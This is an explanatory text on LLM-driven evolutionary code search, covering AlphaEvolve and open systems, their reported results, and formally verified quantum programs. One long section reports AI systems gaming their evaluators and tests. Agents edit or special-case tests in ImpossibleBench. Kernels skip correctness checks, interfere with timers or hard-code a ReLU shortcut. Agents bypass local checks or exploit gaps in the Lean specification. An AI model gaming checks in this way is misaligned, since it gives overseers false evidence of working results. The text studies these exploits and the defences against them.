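The team scored candidates in a simulator, using records of past workloads, and then tested the chosen rule on recent workloads that the search had not used. It beat the existing rule, so Google introduced it across all its data centres. Later measurements agreed with the simulator and showed that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the rule had by then been in production for over a year. Nobody outside Google can check the 0.7%, because it depends on the company's own machines and jobs.

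A mistake in the rule could waste capacity, but it couldn't send a job to a machine without room for it, because Borg lists the suitable machines first and the rule only ranks them.

Google could instead have used deep reinforcement learning to train a neural network to do the ranking. Novikov and colleagues preferred the formula because it performed better and because engineers could understand it, debug it, predict its behaviour and deploy it more easily. They consider these qualities essential in a system on which so much depends. They give no figures for the performance comparison. Since the formula also performed better, Google didn't have to decide how much performance to give up for readable code.

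### Checks on other code at Google

AlphaEvolve also worked on a matrix multiplication kernel used to train Gemini. A kernel is a small program for an accelerator chip, and this one splits large matrices into tiles. The best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices and on details of the chip, and AlphaEvolve evolved the rule that picks it. The team collected matrix shapes from real users, timed candidate rules on half of the shapes and kept the other half for testing. The rule changes only how the kernel divides up the work, so it can't make the product wrong, apart from small differences in rounding. The kernel became 23% faster on average and Gemini's training time fell by 1%, which implies that this kernel accounted for roughly 5% of the training time.

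Another task was riskier because the edits could change the result. AlphaEvolve rewrote compiler-generated code for attention, the central calculation in a transformer. Engineers don't normally edit code in this form. The evaluator compared every new version with the original on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs, although Novikov and colleagues don't describe how, or say whether Google put the code into use. The attention kernel ran 32% faster, and the steps before and after it ran 15% faster.

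In the last case, AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's TPU chips by editing its description in Verilog, a language chip designers use. The designers confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly, and Google included the change in an upcoming chip. Software used later in the design process found the same saving independently, so the finished chip would probably have had it anyway.

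### Sixty-seven mathematics problems

In a November 2025 study, Georgiev and three colleagues, including Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known solutions to 23 problems, matched them on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Some of the problems were already solved, so the most AlphaEvolve could do on those was match the known solution.

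Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the four, told Quanta Magazine that an expert in the right area might have found any one of these results in a few months. The group got comparable results in a day or two, in many areas where they weren't experts.

In most cases AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search for a mathematical object, whereas FunSearch had evolved programs that write one down. Each candidate program receives the best object found so far and a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve it. The program's score is that of the best object it finds. Calling an LLM is slow and expensive compared with testing an object, but one call can produce a search program that tests millions of objects. Early in a run, the successful programs tend to make large improvements to poor objects, while later ones make fine adjustments.

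One problem concerns functions that are never negative and are zero outside an interval of length 1/2. The convolution of such a function f with itself adds up f(x) × f(t − x) over all x, for each value of t. The goal is to make the following ratio as small as possible:

highest value of the convolution / (area under f)²

A constant function gives 2. Mathematicians once suspected that the best possible value was π/2, or about 1.5708, which a simple formula achieves. AlphaEvolve reduced the record from 1.50992 to 1.5032. The value can't go below 1.28, so a large gap remains.

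Anyone can calculate the ratio for the new function, but the function's shape is highly irregular and nobody has a simple description of it. The search programs don't help much because they are so hard to interpret. Georgiev and colleagues used this method only when they didn't need to understand the program.

When they wanted a general pattern, they asked for one program that builds an object of any size, and scored it on many sizes. This was harder but gave some of their most interesting results. A Kakeya set is a set of grid points that contains a complete line in every direction, where lines wrap around at the edges, as they do for cap sets. The aim is to use as few points as possible. For three-dimensional grids with p points along each side, AlphaEvolve found a construction with

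p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points, which works for every prime p that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For p = 13, that is 697 of the grid's 2,197 points. The result slightly improves on the best earlier one.

A list of examples couldn't have proved this for every such prime. Another Google system, Deep Think, derived the formula from AlphaEvolve's program and wrote a proof. The researchers compared the formula with the actual sizes of the sets for several primes. A third system, AlphaProof, then formalized the proof in Lean. In four dimensions, the proof involved more advanced mathematics and was too difficult for AlphaProof. There was also no exact formula to compare with the sizes, so the researchers had to check the proof themselves.

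People's advice also affected the results. On a related problem, AlphaEvolve at first found sets much larger than the best known ones. The researchers then told it what size was possible, without explaining how to achieve it, and it found sets of about that size. Experts in a problem always got much better results than other users. Setting up a problem usually took no more than a few hours, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would guide the system to valid solutions.

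According to Georgiev and colleagues, AlphaEvolve is best at finding results that are within reach of known ideas but would take a person a long time to work out. They don't recommend it for problems that need deep new insights. It also sometimes exploited loopholes in their evaluators.

### Readable code and changes to opaque models

By 2026 AlphaEvolve had produced both ordinary code and changes to neural networks. The examples below come from Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a May report on the system's first year.

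| Use | Reported result | What people end up relying on |
|---|---|---|
| Spanner, a Google database | 20% less extra data written to storage | Readable rules for reorganising stored data |
| FM Logistic's warehouses | Routes improved by 10.4% | A routing program |
| DeepConsensus, which corrects errors in DNA sequencing | 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants | A trained neural network |
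| Power grid planning | Workable solutions in over 88% of cases, up from 14% | A trained neural network |
| Klarna, a payments company | Training speed doubled and quality improved | A trained transformer |

In the last three cases, engineers can read AlphaEvolve's edits to the code, but they still have to test the trained network, as they would for a person's edits. Kohli and Vahdat report in *Find out how AlphaEvolve has gone from research to solving real-life problems* that the power grid result also comes from simulations.

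AlphaEvolve became generally available on Google Cloud on July 9, 2026, after a private preview that began in December 2025. Customers provide a starting program and an evaluator that runs on their own computers. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) quotes many satisfied customers. Klarna's engineers report that AlphaEvolve explored nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks and found changes that none of the engineers would have tried. At the software company JetBrains, engineers still decide what to measure and what to release.

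InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) points out that all of these figures come from Google or its customers, with no independent benchmarks. Some other claims are also hard to assess. A laboratory at Old Dominion University reports that AlphaEvolve rediscovered a 1990s formula for death rates "with no prior knowledge of that literature", but the Gemini models were trained on huge amounts of text, which could easily have included the formula.

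### Open systems and independent tests

AlphaEvolve's code is not public, so outside researchers mostly study similar systems. OpenEvolve reimplements its main ideas as open-source software. ShinkaEvolve, from the company Sakana AI, is designed to need fewer attempts. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) describes how the system rejects new programs that are too similar to old ones and learns which of several LLMs to use. The paper also reports a better circle packing than AlphaEvolve's. These results show that the general method works outside Google, but they can't confirm Google's production figures. Direct comparisons are also difficult, so *CodeEvolve* (2025), which introduces another open system, has to rely on AlphaEvolve's published scores.

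The broadest early test was *Barbarians at the Gate*, in which Cheng and colleagues applied OpenEvolve to 11 problems in computer systems. One was deciding when a job with a deadline should use spot instances, spare cloud machines that cost 60 to 90% less than ordinary ones but that the provider can take back at any time. The best published policy uses any available spot instance when the job falls behind schedule. Because every switch requires setup time, a series of short-lived machines can put the job even further behind. OpenEvolve's policy tracks how stable the spot instances have been and, if there is time to spare, waits for a reliable one.

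This saved an average of 7% more than the published policy, and every simulated job met its deadline. The search took five hours and cost less than $20. The researchers could understand this policy and all the other evolved programs, partly because each was small. One weakness is that they measured the final result on all the test cases, including the 30% used during the search.

Another problem was how to spread the workload of a large AI model's parts, called experts, evenly across several GPUs. An effective method is to sort the experts by workload and deal them out in a zigzag. With four GPUs and workloads from 8 down to 1, the first four experts go to GPUs 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the next four to GPUs 4, 3, 2 and 1. Each GPU has a total workload of 9. An AI company already had an unpublished program that used this idea. Cheng and colleagues report that OpenEvolve's version balanced the workload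 equally well and was five times as fast, although they list it as only twice as fast in their summary of results.

In a more systematic test two months later, the same group compared OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and a third system, GEPA, on ten problems (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Let the Barbarians In*). They ran each system three times with each of two LLMs, for 100 rounds per run. ShinkaEvolve produced a program for distributing experts that was 13 times as fast as the company's. But ShinkaEvolve's average score on that problem was slightly below the human design's, which shows how much a best result can differ from a typical one.

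The spot instance result also looked weaker. OpenEvolve's average cost was now 6 to 11% higher than the published policy's, although the earlier search had run for 400 rounds. Only GEPA beat the policy on average. On two other problems, moving data between clouds and coordinating groups of AI agents, none of the systems matched the human design on average. They did better on several others, including repairing faulty network measurements and placing AI models on GPUs. Evolved programs can therefore beat expert designs at low cost, but a single run may not produce one that does.

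Programs that score well during the search don't always do well on new data. In *The Little Scientist* (2026), the top-scoring programs from the end of three open systems' runs did poorly on held-out data, while programs from the middle of the runs did better.

It is also unclear how much the evolutionary search adds to what a modern LLM can do without it. The title of *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) states its conclusion. Singh (2026) adapted OpenEvolve to business software in *CodeEvolve*, which is unrelated to the earlier system of the same name. Singh reports that the search made seven slow functions about 15 times as fast on average, but that it beat a single request to an LLM on only five of them.

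*How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* (2026) compared OpenEvolve with general coding agents on the problem of finding the shortest route through many cities. On four maps with more than 20,000 cities each, OpenEvolve's routes had average gaps of about 0.03 to 0.04%. An agent that was improving an existing program, with an LLM from the same developer, had gaps of 0.005 to 0.010%. When the same agent wrote a program from scratch, its gaps rose to between 0.33 and 0.41%, so a good starting program made more difference on these maps than the choice between the agent and OpenEvolve. A solver designed by people had the smallest average gap on all four maps. OpenEvolve did better than the agent in other parts of the test.

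## When a search exploits its evaluator

A search keeps whatever scores best, so if the evaluator has a flaw, the search may return a candidate that exploits it without doing the task. Researchers call this an evaluator exploit or, in reinforcement learning, reward hacking. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that developers must design training tasks carefully, or models may learn unintended solutions that earn a high reward.

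### The cheapest way to score

Suppose an evaluator gives each candidate sorting program the list 3, 1, 2 and checks only that no number in the output is followed by a smaller one. The table shows how four candidates do on this check and on two stricter ones.

| Candidate | Output | In order? | Right length? | Same numbers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts correctly | 1, 2, 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Returns an empty list | nothing | Yes | No | No |
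| Repeats the first number | 3, 3, 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Returns the list unchanged | 3, 1, 2 | No | Yes | Yes |

If the evaluator for a sorting program checks only that the output is in order, a program that always returns an empty list gets full marks. Adding a length check excludes that program, but one that returns 3, 3, 3 for any three numbers still passes. Of these checks, only comparing the numbers in the output with those in the input excludes both programs.

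A larger search is more likely to find such a flaw. Suppose one random program in a thousand returns an empty list and one in a million sorts correctly. A search of 100 programs has about a 10% chance of including an empty-list program. A search of 10,000 will almost certainly include one, but has only a 1% chance of including a correct program. If the evaluator also rewards speed, an empty-list program will outscore every correct one, however long the search runs.

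A more capable LLM may exploit its evaluator more or less often, because it is better at finding both exploits and legitimate solutions. *Kevin* (2025), which trained LLMs to write GPU code, found frequent exploits by small models that seldom wrote correct code. The exploits were often the only attempts that earned any reward, so training reinforced them. The researchers switched to a stronger model, but it still left the hardest part of some tasks to existing library code, and they also had to tighten the scoring rules.

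### Early cases from digital evolution

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) includes first-hand accounts of searches that exploited their evaluators. In one, researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs used GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving them, on a sorting program. Their tests checked only whether the output was in order, and GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list. In another GenProg experiment, the evaluator compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the evaluator then gave every candidate a perfect score.

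In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software for braking aircraft as they land on a carrier. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, which made Feldt suspicious because the problem was hard. The simulator could store only numbers up to a certain size, and larger ones rolled over to zero. When a program applied an enormous force, the simulator therefore recorded zero force and scored the landing as perfectly gentle.

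Fixing one flaw in an evaluator can expose another. Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, and at first measured how high their centre of gravity got. Some of the winners were tall towers that never moved. Krcah then measured the height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. This produced creatures with a heavy head on a long pole, which toppled over and swung their foot into the air.

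Lehman and colleagues picked the best stories from 90 submissions, so their collection shows that exploits occur in many kinds of search, but not how often. They suggest that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing what the experimenter wanted.

### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined LLMs with evolutionary search to write kernels for Nvidia's GPUs. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company claimed the kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary code in PyTorch, a standard library for building neural networks.

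Outsiders tested the kernels within days. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model* reports that one user measured a threefold slowdown and that Lucas Beyer of OpenAI traced the problem to a subtle error in the code. In a statement reproduced in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, Sakana acknowledged that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluator, which let some kernels skip the correctness check, and had also found exploits in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana apologised, tightened the evaluator and promised to revise its paper.

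The benchmark was KernelBench, a public set of 250 kernel-writing tasks. Sakana's follow-up, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), gives examples of kernels that passed KernelBench's checks with false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times, and introduces a stricter benchmark called robust-kbench.

People who use Sakana's public archive of about 30,000 kernels still have to filter it. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) describes a comparison on 59 tasks. For each task, the researchers started with the fastest kernel that the archive listed as correct. If it exploited the evaluator or only called PyTorch, they rejected it and tried the next fastest.

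### Loose checks in mathematics

Georgiev and colleagues also saw what they call a "cheating phenomenon" when they used AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems. It often arose when a condition had to hold everywhere but the evaluator checked it at only a limited number of points.

In the researchers' first experiment, AlphaEvolve could propose any mathematical function, and the evaluator estimated areas under curves numerically. AlphaEvolve always found a highly irregular function that exploited the estimate and got an impossibly high score. A function can, for example, be low at every point the evaluator samples and high in between, so the evaluator underestimates its area. The researchers wrote that if they tried the problem again, they would allow only bounded step functions with steps of a fixed width. A computer can calculate the area under such a function exactly by adding up rectangles.

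Another problem is to find how few triangles a large network can have if it contains a given share of all possible lines. Mathematicians already know the answer. With half of all possible lines, a network can avoid triangles completely, but with two thirds it must contain at least 22.2% of all possible triangles. AlphaEvolve had to produce 100 networks, each giving one point on a chart of triangles against lines. The evaluator joined neighbouring points with straight segments and scored smaller areas under them as better.

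AlphaEvolve's score was better than the best possible one because the straight lines between its points ran below the true curve, which bulges upwards between the two values above. A network with 60% of the lines must have at least 14.2% of the triangles, but a straight line between the two points passes through 13.3%, which no network can achieve. AlphaEvolve had spaced its networks so that the straight lines cut off as much of the bulge as possible.

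The researchers used two facts to correct the evaluator. The minimum share of triangles never falls as the share of lines grows, and it rises by at most three percentage points for each extra percentage point of lines. The new evaluator draws a horizontal line to the left from each network's point and a line of slope 3 to the right, and counts only the area below all of these lines. At 60%, the two points now give a value of 22.2%. This is too high, but adding networks in between brings it closer to the true value, and no set of networks can score better than the true curve. The researchers noticed the exploit because they knew the best possible score, but on an unsolved problem they could have mistaken the same result for a discovery.

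They tightened other evaluators in advance. In a problem about seven cylinders that all touch one another, the search could have exploited rounding errors by making cylinders nearly parallel, so the evaluator required every contact to lie inside a cube with sides of length 100. For two problems about functions built from polynomials, they wrote slower evaluators that used exact fractions, because ordinary rounded arithmetic was unreliable.

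### How often LLMs exploit tests

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often LLM agents exploit tests by giving them programming tasks that no honest solution could pass. An LLM changed the tests so that they contradicted the written instructions. In one version of each task, a single expected answer was wrong, such as 3 where the instructions implied 2. In the other, the tests required two different answers for the same input. The researchers told the agents to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone and stop if the tests were faulty, so any pass counted as an exploit.

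Each of the 103 short algorithm tasks and 349 tasks from real software projects came in two versions, one whose tests included one wrong answer and one whose tests contradicted each other. GPT-5 passed 76% of the software tasks with one wrong answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but only 2.9% of the short tasks with one wrong answer. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that detected a particular test and returned the answer needed to pass it.

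More capable models generally exploited the tests more often, but two newer Claude models did so less often than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, so capability is not the only influence. These rates don't measure how often agents exploit tests in ordinary work, where an honest solution can pass.

Letting agents retry after a failure, as most searches do, raised the average pass rate on the contradictory software tasks from 33% to 38%. Instructions had a much larger effect. GPT-5 passed 92% of the short contradictory tasks under loose instructions, but only 1% when told to stop and report faulty tests. OpenAI's o3 still passed 33% under the same strict instructions. Letting agents hand a faulty task to a person cut GPT-5's pass rate on the contradictory software tasks from 54% to 9%, but helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

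Studies of GPU kernels measure exploits on tasks that do have honest solutions. In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), agents tried to speed up kernels from real applications, and automatic checks rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5%, as exploits. These were the most common kinds:

| Exploit | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating with less precision than the task required | 259 | 6.4% |
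| Interfering with the timer | 134 | 3.3% |
| Doing work where the timer didn't record it | 100 | 2.5% |
| Saving answers from the correctness check and reusing them during timing | 67 | 1.6% |

The true rate may be higher, because these figures include only the exploits that the checks caught.

In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked seven leading LLMs to write kernels for the KernelBench tasks and kept the fastest correct one of five attempts. GPT-5.5's kernels were on average 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch under the standard evaluation, but only 0.88 times as fast under a stricter one.

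The most extreme exploit involved an operation called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves all others unchanged. The standard test used only numbers between 0 and 1, so the correct output was the same as the input. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned its input unchanged whenever the input had the same dimensions as the test input, and did the calculation properly otherwise. The kernel appeared to be 374 times as fast as PyTorch. Zhang and colleagues added hidden tests that multiplied the inputs by 3, 0.01 and −1, and the negative numbers exposed the shortcut.

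Exploits explain only part of the drop from 1.43 to 0.88. The standard evaluation had timed PyTorch with a fast mode of the GPU switched off, so a kernel could appear faster just by using that mode. On tasks that chain several operations, the fairer comparison lowered GPT-5.5's average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests then lowered it only to 0.85. Some kernels that failed the hidden tests contained ordinary numerical mistakes rather than exploits.

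### Defences and their limits

Exact arithmetic prevents a search from exploiting rounding errors, but it is slow and can restrict what the search finds. In a problem about points and lines, Georgiev and colleagues allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with fractional slopes, so that the evaluator could check exactly whether a point was on a line. Some arrangements don't fit on such a grid, so the search could not have found them. Exact arithmetic also can't correct an evaluator that measures the wrong thing, and the straight lines in the triangle problem would have been just as misleading with exact fractions.

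Held-out cases, which the search never sees, catch candidates that depend on particular test inputs, but they don't catch every exploit. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 453 kernels still appeared faster than PyTorch after the stricter evaluation. Two LLMs examined the code and agreed that six kernels were suspicious, and a manual review found that four of these were real exploits. The researchers also dropped three KernelBench tasks whose correct output is zero for every input, because a program that returns zeros without calculating anything would pass any test.

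Held-out cases also stop being independent if their results guide the search. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model shown which hidden tests it failed could adjust its output to pass them without fixing the underlying error. In ImpossibleBench, hiding all the tests cut the rate of exploits to nearly zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original tasks.

A second evaluator helps most if it works differently from the first and the candidate can't interfere with it. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs each kernel inside software that serves a complete language model, then measures the model's accuracy and response time in separate processes. A kernel that reuses old answers would make the model less accurate, and the kernel can't access the timer. But if both evaluators are built on the same mistaken assumption, such as that all inputs are positive, their agreement is weak evidence that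 the candidate is correct.

People can't read every candidate in a large search, but they can start with the highest-scoring ones, where exploits tend to appear. The false ReLU kernel had the highest speed-up in the benchmark. An exploit with a modest gain, such as slightly reduced precision, is harder to spot this way.

LLMs can review more code than people can, but they miss many exploits. When Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models look for exploits, the models caught 86 to 89% on the short tasks but only 42 to 65% on the software tasks. In one case the reviewing model accepted an agent's justification of incorrect behaviour as "backward compatibility". *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes combining an LLM reviewer with an automatic analysis of which code a program can reach.

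### Speeding up the checker itself

*AI as a research partner* (Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan, 2025) describes a Google project in which AlphaEvolve improved both the candidates and the procedure for checking them. One of the problems was MAX-4-CUT, the problem of dividing the points of a network into four groups so that as many lines as possible run between different groups. Computer scientists don't expect to find a fast method that always gives the best division, so they ask how close to the best a fast method can be guaranteed to get.

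Proofs about this limit can use a gadget, a small network that translates pieces of a problem already known to be hard into pieces of MAX-4-CUT. A better gadget strengthens the theorem without changing the rest of the proof. AlphaEvolve found a gadget with 19 points, in which some lines count up to 1,429 times as much as others. This gadget implies that guaranteeing even 98.7% of the best possible result is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. The previous limit was 98.83%.

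Checking a gadget by brute force is slow because there are 4¹⁹, or about 275 billion, ways to assign 19 points to four groups. AlphaEvolve made the checker 10,000 times as fast, partly by ruling out many possibilities at once. This allowed the search to explore much larger gadgets, but it would also favour any bad ones that the faster checker wrongly accepted.

The researchers therefore confirmed the final gadgets with the original brute-force program. An error in the faster checker could have wasted computing time or hidden a better gadget, but it couldn't have made the theorem false, because the theorem depends only on the original program and the proof that uses the gadget.

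## Programs discovered together with formal proofs, 2026

In November 2026, researchers at Google reported a search that accepts a program only with a formal proof of its correctness and resource use. Their LLM agents found programs for quantum computers that use fewer resources. Nobody could have tested most of these programs. The proofs rule out only programs that violate the specification, so mistakes in the specification matter more than before.

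### Working backwards through a program

A correctness statement has three parts: a precondition that holds before the program runs, the program itself, and a postcondition that must hold when it finishes. Computer scientists call this a Hoare triple, after Tony Hoare. The following program swaps the values of x and y with the help of a spare variable t, where := means "store the value on the right in the variable on the left":

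t := x

x := y

y := t

The precondition is that x = a and y = b, for any values a and b. The postcondition is that x = b and y = a. The proof starts from the postcondition and moves up one line at a time. If a line stores e in v, the condition that must hold before it is the condition that must hold after it, with every v replaced by e.

| Point in the program | Condition that must hold there |
|---|---|
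| At the end | x = b and y = a |
| Before y := t | x = b and t = a |
| Before x := y | y = b and t = a |
| Before t := x | y = b and x = a |

The last condition is the precondition, so the program is correct for every pair of values. The same method shows that the program is wrong if it leaves out t and runs x := y, then y := x. Working backwards gives y = b and y = a, which can both be true only if the two starting values are equal.

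In a quantum program, a condition can hold to a degree between 0 and 1, much like a probability. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QEDIA*, give the example of a program that attempts an operation up to N times and stops when it succeeds. A failed attempt leaves the data unchanged. They proved that the program succeeds with probability at least 1 − 4^(−N), which is 99.9% for five attempts.

### What people have to trust

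Lean checks proofs with a small program called the kernel. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) points out that the kernel guarantees only that a particular proof establishes a particular formal statement. People have to check by other means that the statement expresses what they intended.

Reviewers also have to check which axioms, or unproved assumptions, the proof uses. Lean lets anyone add an axiom, so an agent could add the theorem it is supposed to prove as an axiom and then cite it. One Lean command, native_decide, accepts the result of running compiled code. Reviewers then have to trust the whole compiler as well as the kernel, and compiler bugs have allowed proofs of a contradiction, from which any statement follows.

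Errors in the software around the kernel can also lead to proofs being accepted without a proper check. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, a command that searches for proofs could report success for a theorem the kernel had not properly checked. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that at least three of the claimed proofs from the LLM DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. Lean's developers have fixed the bug, and the Lean community has released Comparator, a separate tool for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

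### Filling the gaps in a specification

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in combinations of 0 and 1, and processes it with operations called gates. On the error-corrected machines that engineers hope to build, one kind of gate, the T gate, accounts for most of the resources used in computing. In *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026) therefore measure the resource use of most programs by multiplying the number of qubits by the number of T gates.

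For each problem, researchers write a Lean file containing the correctness theorem and the rules for counting the resources a program uses. They put "sorry", Lean's placeholder for missing content, where the program, the amount of workspace and the proofs should go. Agents based on Gemini 4 fill in these gaps. The agents can use simulations, numerical optimisation and informal arguments, but only a finished Lean file counts as a solution.

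An external verifier then replays each submission in a clean environment that the agents can't change. It uses Comparator to confirm that the theorem and every definition it depends on match the researchers' frozen version. It also checks that the proof has no gaps and uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and that the proved cost equals the claimed one.

Each researcher ran a separate team of agents. The teams shared verified programs, partial proofs and notes on failed ideas through a wiki, and met every four hours in online conferences to criticise one another's proposals. Because the verifier had checked the shared programs, a team could build on another's work without reviewing its code. On average across the three scientific simulations, 61% of the cost reduction came from ideas within a team, 24% from conferences and 15% from the wiki.

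### Results on five problems

The table compares four of the resulting programs with the best earlier designs, as the researchers calculated them.

| Task | Earlier design | Program found | Reduction in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating the arcsine of a number | 245 qubits, 440,576 T gates | 100 qubits, 3,698 T gates | Over 290 times |
| Energy loss of a particle in fusion fuel | 5,650 qubits, 959 billion T gates | 4,338 qubits, 106 billion T gates | 11.8 times |
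| Light-driven motion in a 47-atom molecule | 6,198 qubits, 804 billion T gates | 6,033 qubits, 100 billion T gates | 8.22 times |
| Energy levels of an enzyme that breaks down medicines | 481 qubits, 2.26 billion T gates | 333 qubits, 1.31 billion T gates | 2.49 times |

The fifth problem was to find marked items in a long list when a quantum computer can look up several entries at once. The agents tried to minimize the expected number of rounds of lookups for 121 combinations of the number of marked items and the number of simultaneous lookups. They reduced it by a factor of up to 2.57 for finding all the marked items and up to 1.22 for finding any one of them. When only one item was marked, they did no better than a direct combination of two published methods.

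The fusion program uses a shortcut that would be unjustified without its proof. The electrical force at a grid point depends on n, the number of electrons there, and the circuit has to apply a factor equal to 1 − n, apart from a constant. The agents' circuit applies cos(πn/2) instead, which takes less computation because its absolute value never exceeds 1.

| Electrons at the point | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
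|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − n | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| cos(πn/2) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The two agree when a point holds up to two electrons but differ when it holds three. Electrons with the same spin can't occupy the same point, and there are only two spins, so a real system never has three electrons at one point. The specification covers only states that obey this rule, and the agents proved in Lean that such states never have more than two electrons at a point. Like AlphaDev's swap move, the shortcut depends on a condition that holds beforehand, and anyone who reuses the circuit where that condition fails will get wrong answers.

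The specification for the 47-atom molecule requires a correct result for every state, including physically impossible ones, because the earlier design met that standard. The agents therefore had to reduce the number of gates in other ways. One was to treat a nucleus with a charge of 8 as eight unit charges at the same place. The circuit could then give every charge equal weight and skip a step that uses many gates to prepare unequal weights.

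Shirobokov and colleagues could explain most of the savings. In the enzyme program, 96% of the T gates saved per step come from giving each term of the calculation, or each pair of terms, its own qubit, so the circuit no longer has to look up rotation angles in a table. Earlier researchers had tried a version of this, found it slightly worse because it needed more qubits, and suggested combining it with the usual method. The agents worked out such a combination and proved that it needed fewer T gates.

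### Why tests would not have been enough

An ordinary computer generally needs 2^n numbers to describe the state of n qubits. For the enzyme program's 333 qubits, 2^n has 101 digits. Existing quantum computers are far too small to run the scientific programs. Testing would be difficult even on a large enough machine because, as Ren and colleagues explain, measuring a quantum state generally changes it, and an unknown state cannot be copied to examine later. The list-searching results also apply to all sufficiently long lists, which no finite number of tests can cover.

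The arcsine program is the exception. If a circuit uses only certain gates, each definite input stays a single string of 0s and 1s, apart from a sign, so an ordinary computer can follow it. The agents first used fast tests to search among these circuits and found a program with 102 qubits and 4,884 T gates. This program already required about 217 times fewer resources than the earlier design.

They then continued in Lean and reduced the cost by another 26%. Some of this reduction came from circuits that the fast tests could also have handled. Only the last step, an 11% reduction, used gates outside the restricted set. Formal proof therefore did little to guide the search to the study's largest improvement, but it does establish that the final circuit is correct for every input.

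### Loopholes in the specifications

Shirobokov and colleagues describe two kinds of flawed submission, without listing individual cases. Some had broken proofs, and others had cost estimates from an inaccurate script. A few of these had bypassed the checks on the agents' own machines. The external verifier and criticism at the conferences filtered them out.

The others had valid proofs but exploited the specification. Some lowered the official cost without improving the circuit, by exploiting how Toffoli gates were counted. A Toffoli gate flips one qubit if two others are both 1, and in this study it takes four T gates to build. If a specification counted it as only three, for example, agents could lower the cost by rearranging a circuit to contain more Toffoli gates. The proof of the lower cost would be correct, so a proof checker would accept it. The researchers and teams closed such loopholes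 by revising the specifications.

The enzyme problem shows how easily an empty program can satisfy a reasonable-looking specification. The task is to estimate energy levels to within 0.001 hartree (a unit of energy used in chemistry). If the specification had covered only the lowest level, a circuit with no gates could have passed by always returning a fixed number close to the right answer. To prevent this, the specification requires the same circuit to work for every level up to 0.1 hartree above the lowest. A fixed number fails this test because it can be within 0.001 hartree of two levels only if they are no more than 0.002 hartree apart.

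### Is it enough to review the specification?

According to Shirobokov and colleagues, researchers need to review only the physical model and the cost rules in the specification, and can leave the verifier to check the programs and proofs. This is largely right for establishing that a program meets its specification. Nobody has to read an agent's proof, which may run to thousands of lines, if the kernel accepts it and the theorem is unaltered.

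The specification, however, extends beyond one file to every definition behind the theorem, such as what each gate does and how a program changes the state of the qubits. A mistake in any of these would affect every result that depends on it. The researchers defined how programs run forwards and proved in Lean that their rules for working backwards always agree with that definition, so a reviewer who has checked the forward definition doesn't have to check the backward rules.

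The counting loopholes are evidence against relying on review alone. Experts wrote those specifications carefully, but some of the flaws were discovered only when agents exploited them. Reading the winning programs, or at least finding out where their savings come from, is therefore still a useful check on the specification. It is also the only way to notice a valid but surprising shortcut, such as the one in the fusion program.

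The proofs also don't cover the comparisons with earlier designs. The researchers calculated the resource estimates for those designs themselves, and were often strict. For the enzyme, they applied recent improvements that roughly halved the published estimate before making the comparison. For the arcsine, they used a design from 2018 and noted that a newer circuit for one of its steps could cut the resources it needs by up to a factor of three. That would reduce the improvement from 290 times to about 100 times, although the 2018 design is also less accurate than the new program.

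A verified program may not have been written out in full. The program for the 47-atom molecule needs about 3.3 million rotations. The Lean proof shows that suitable rotations exist but does not list them, and nobody has yet calculated them, although a method is known. The earlier design has the same gap. A program can also meet its specification without answering the scientific question behind it. Chemists want to know which of the enzyme's closely spaced states has the lowest energy. Finding out would take greater accuracy and a larger model than the specification requires.

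### Checking circuits without a general proof

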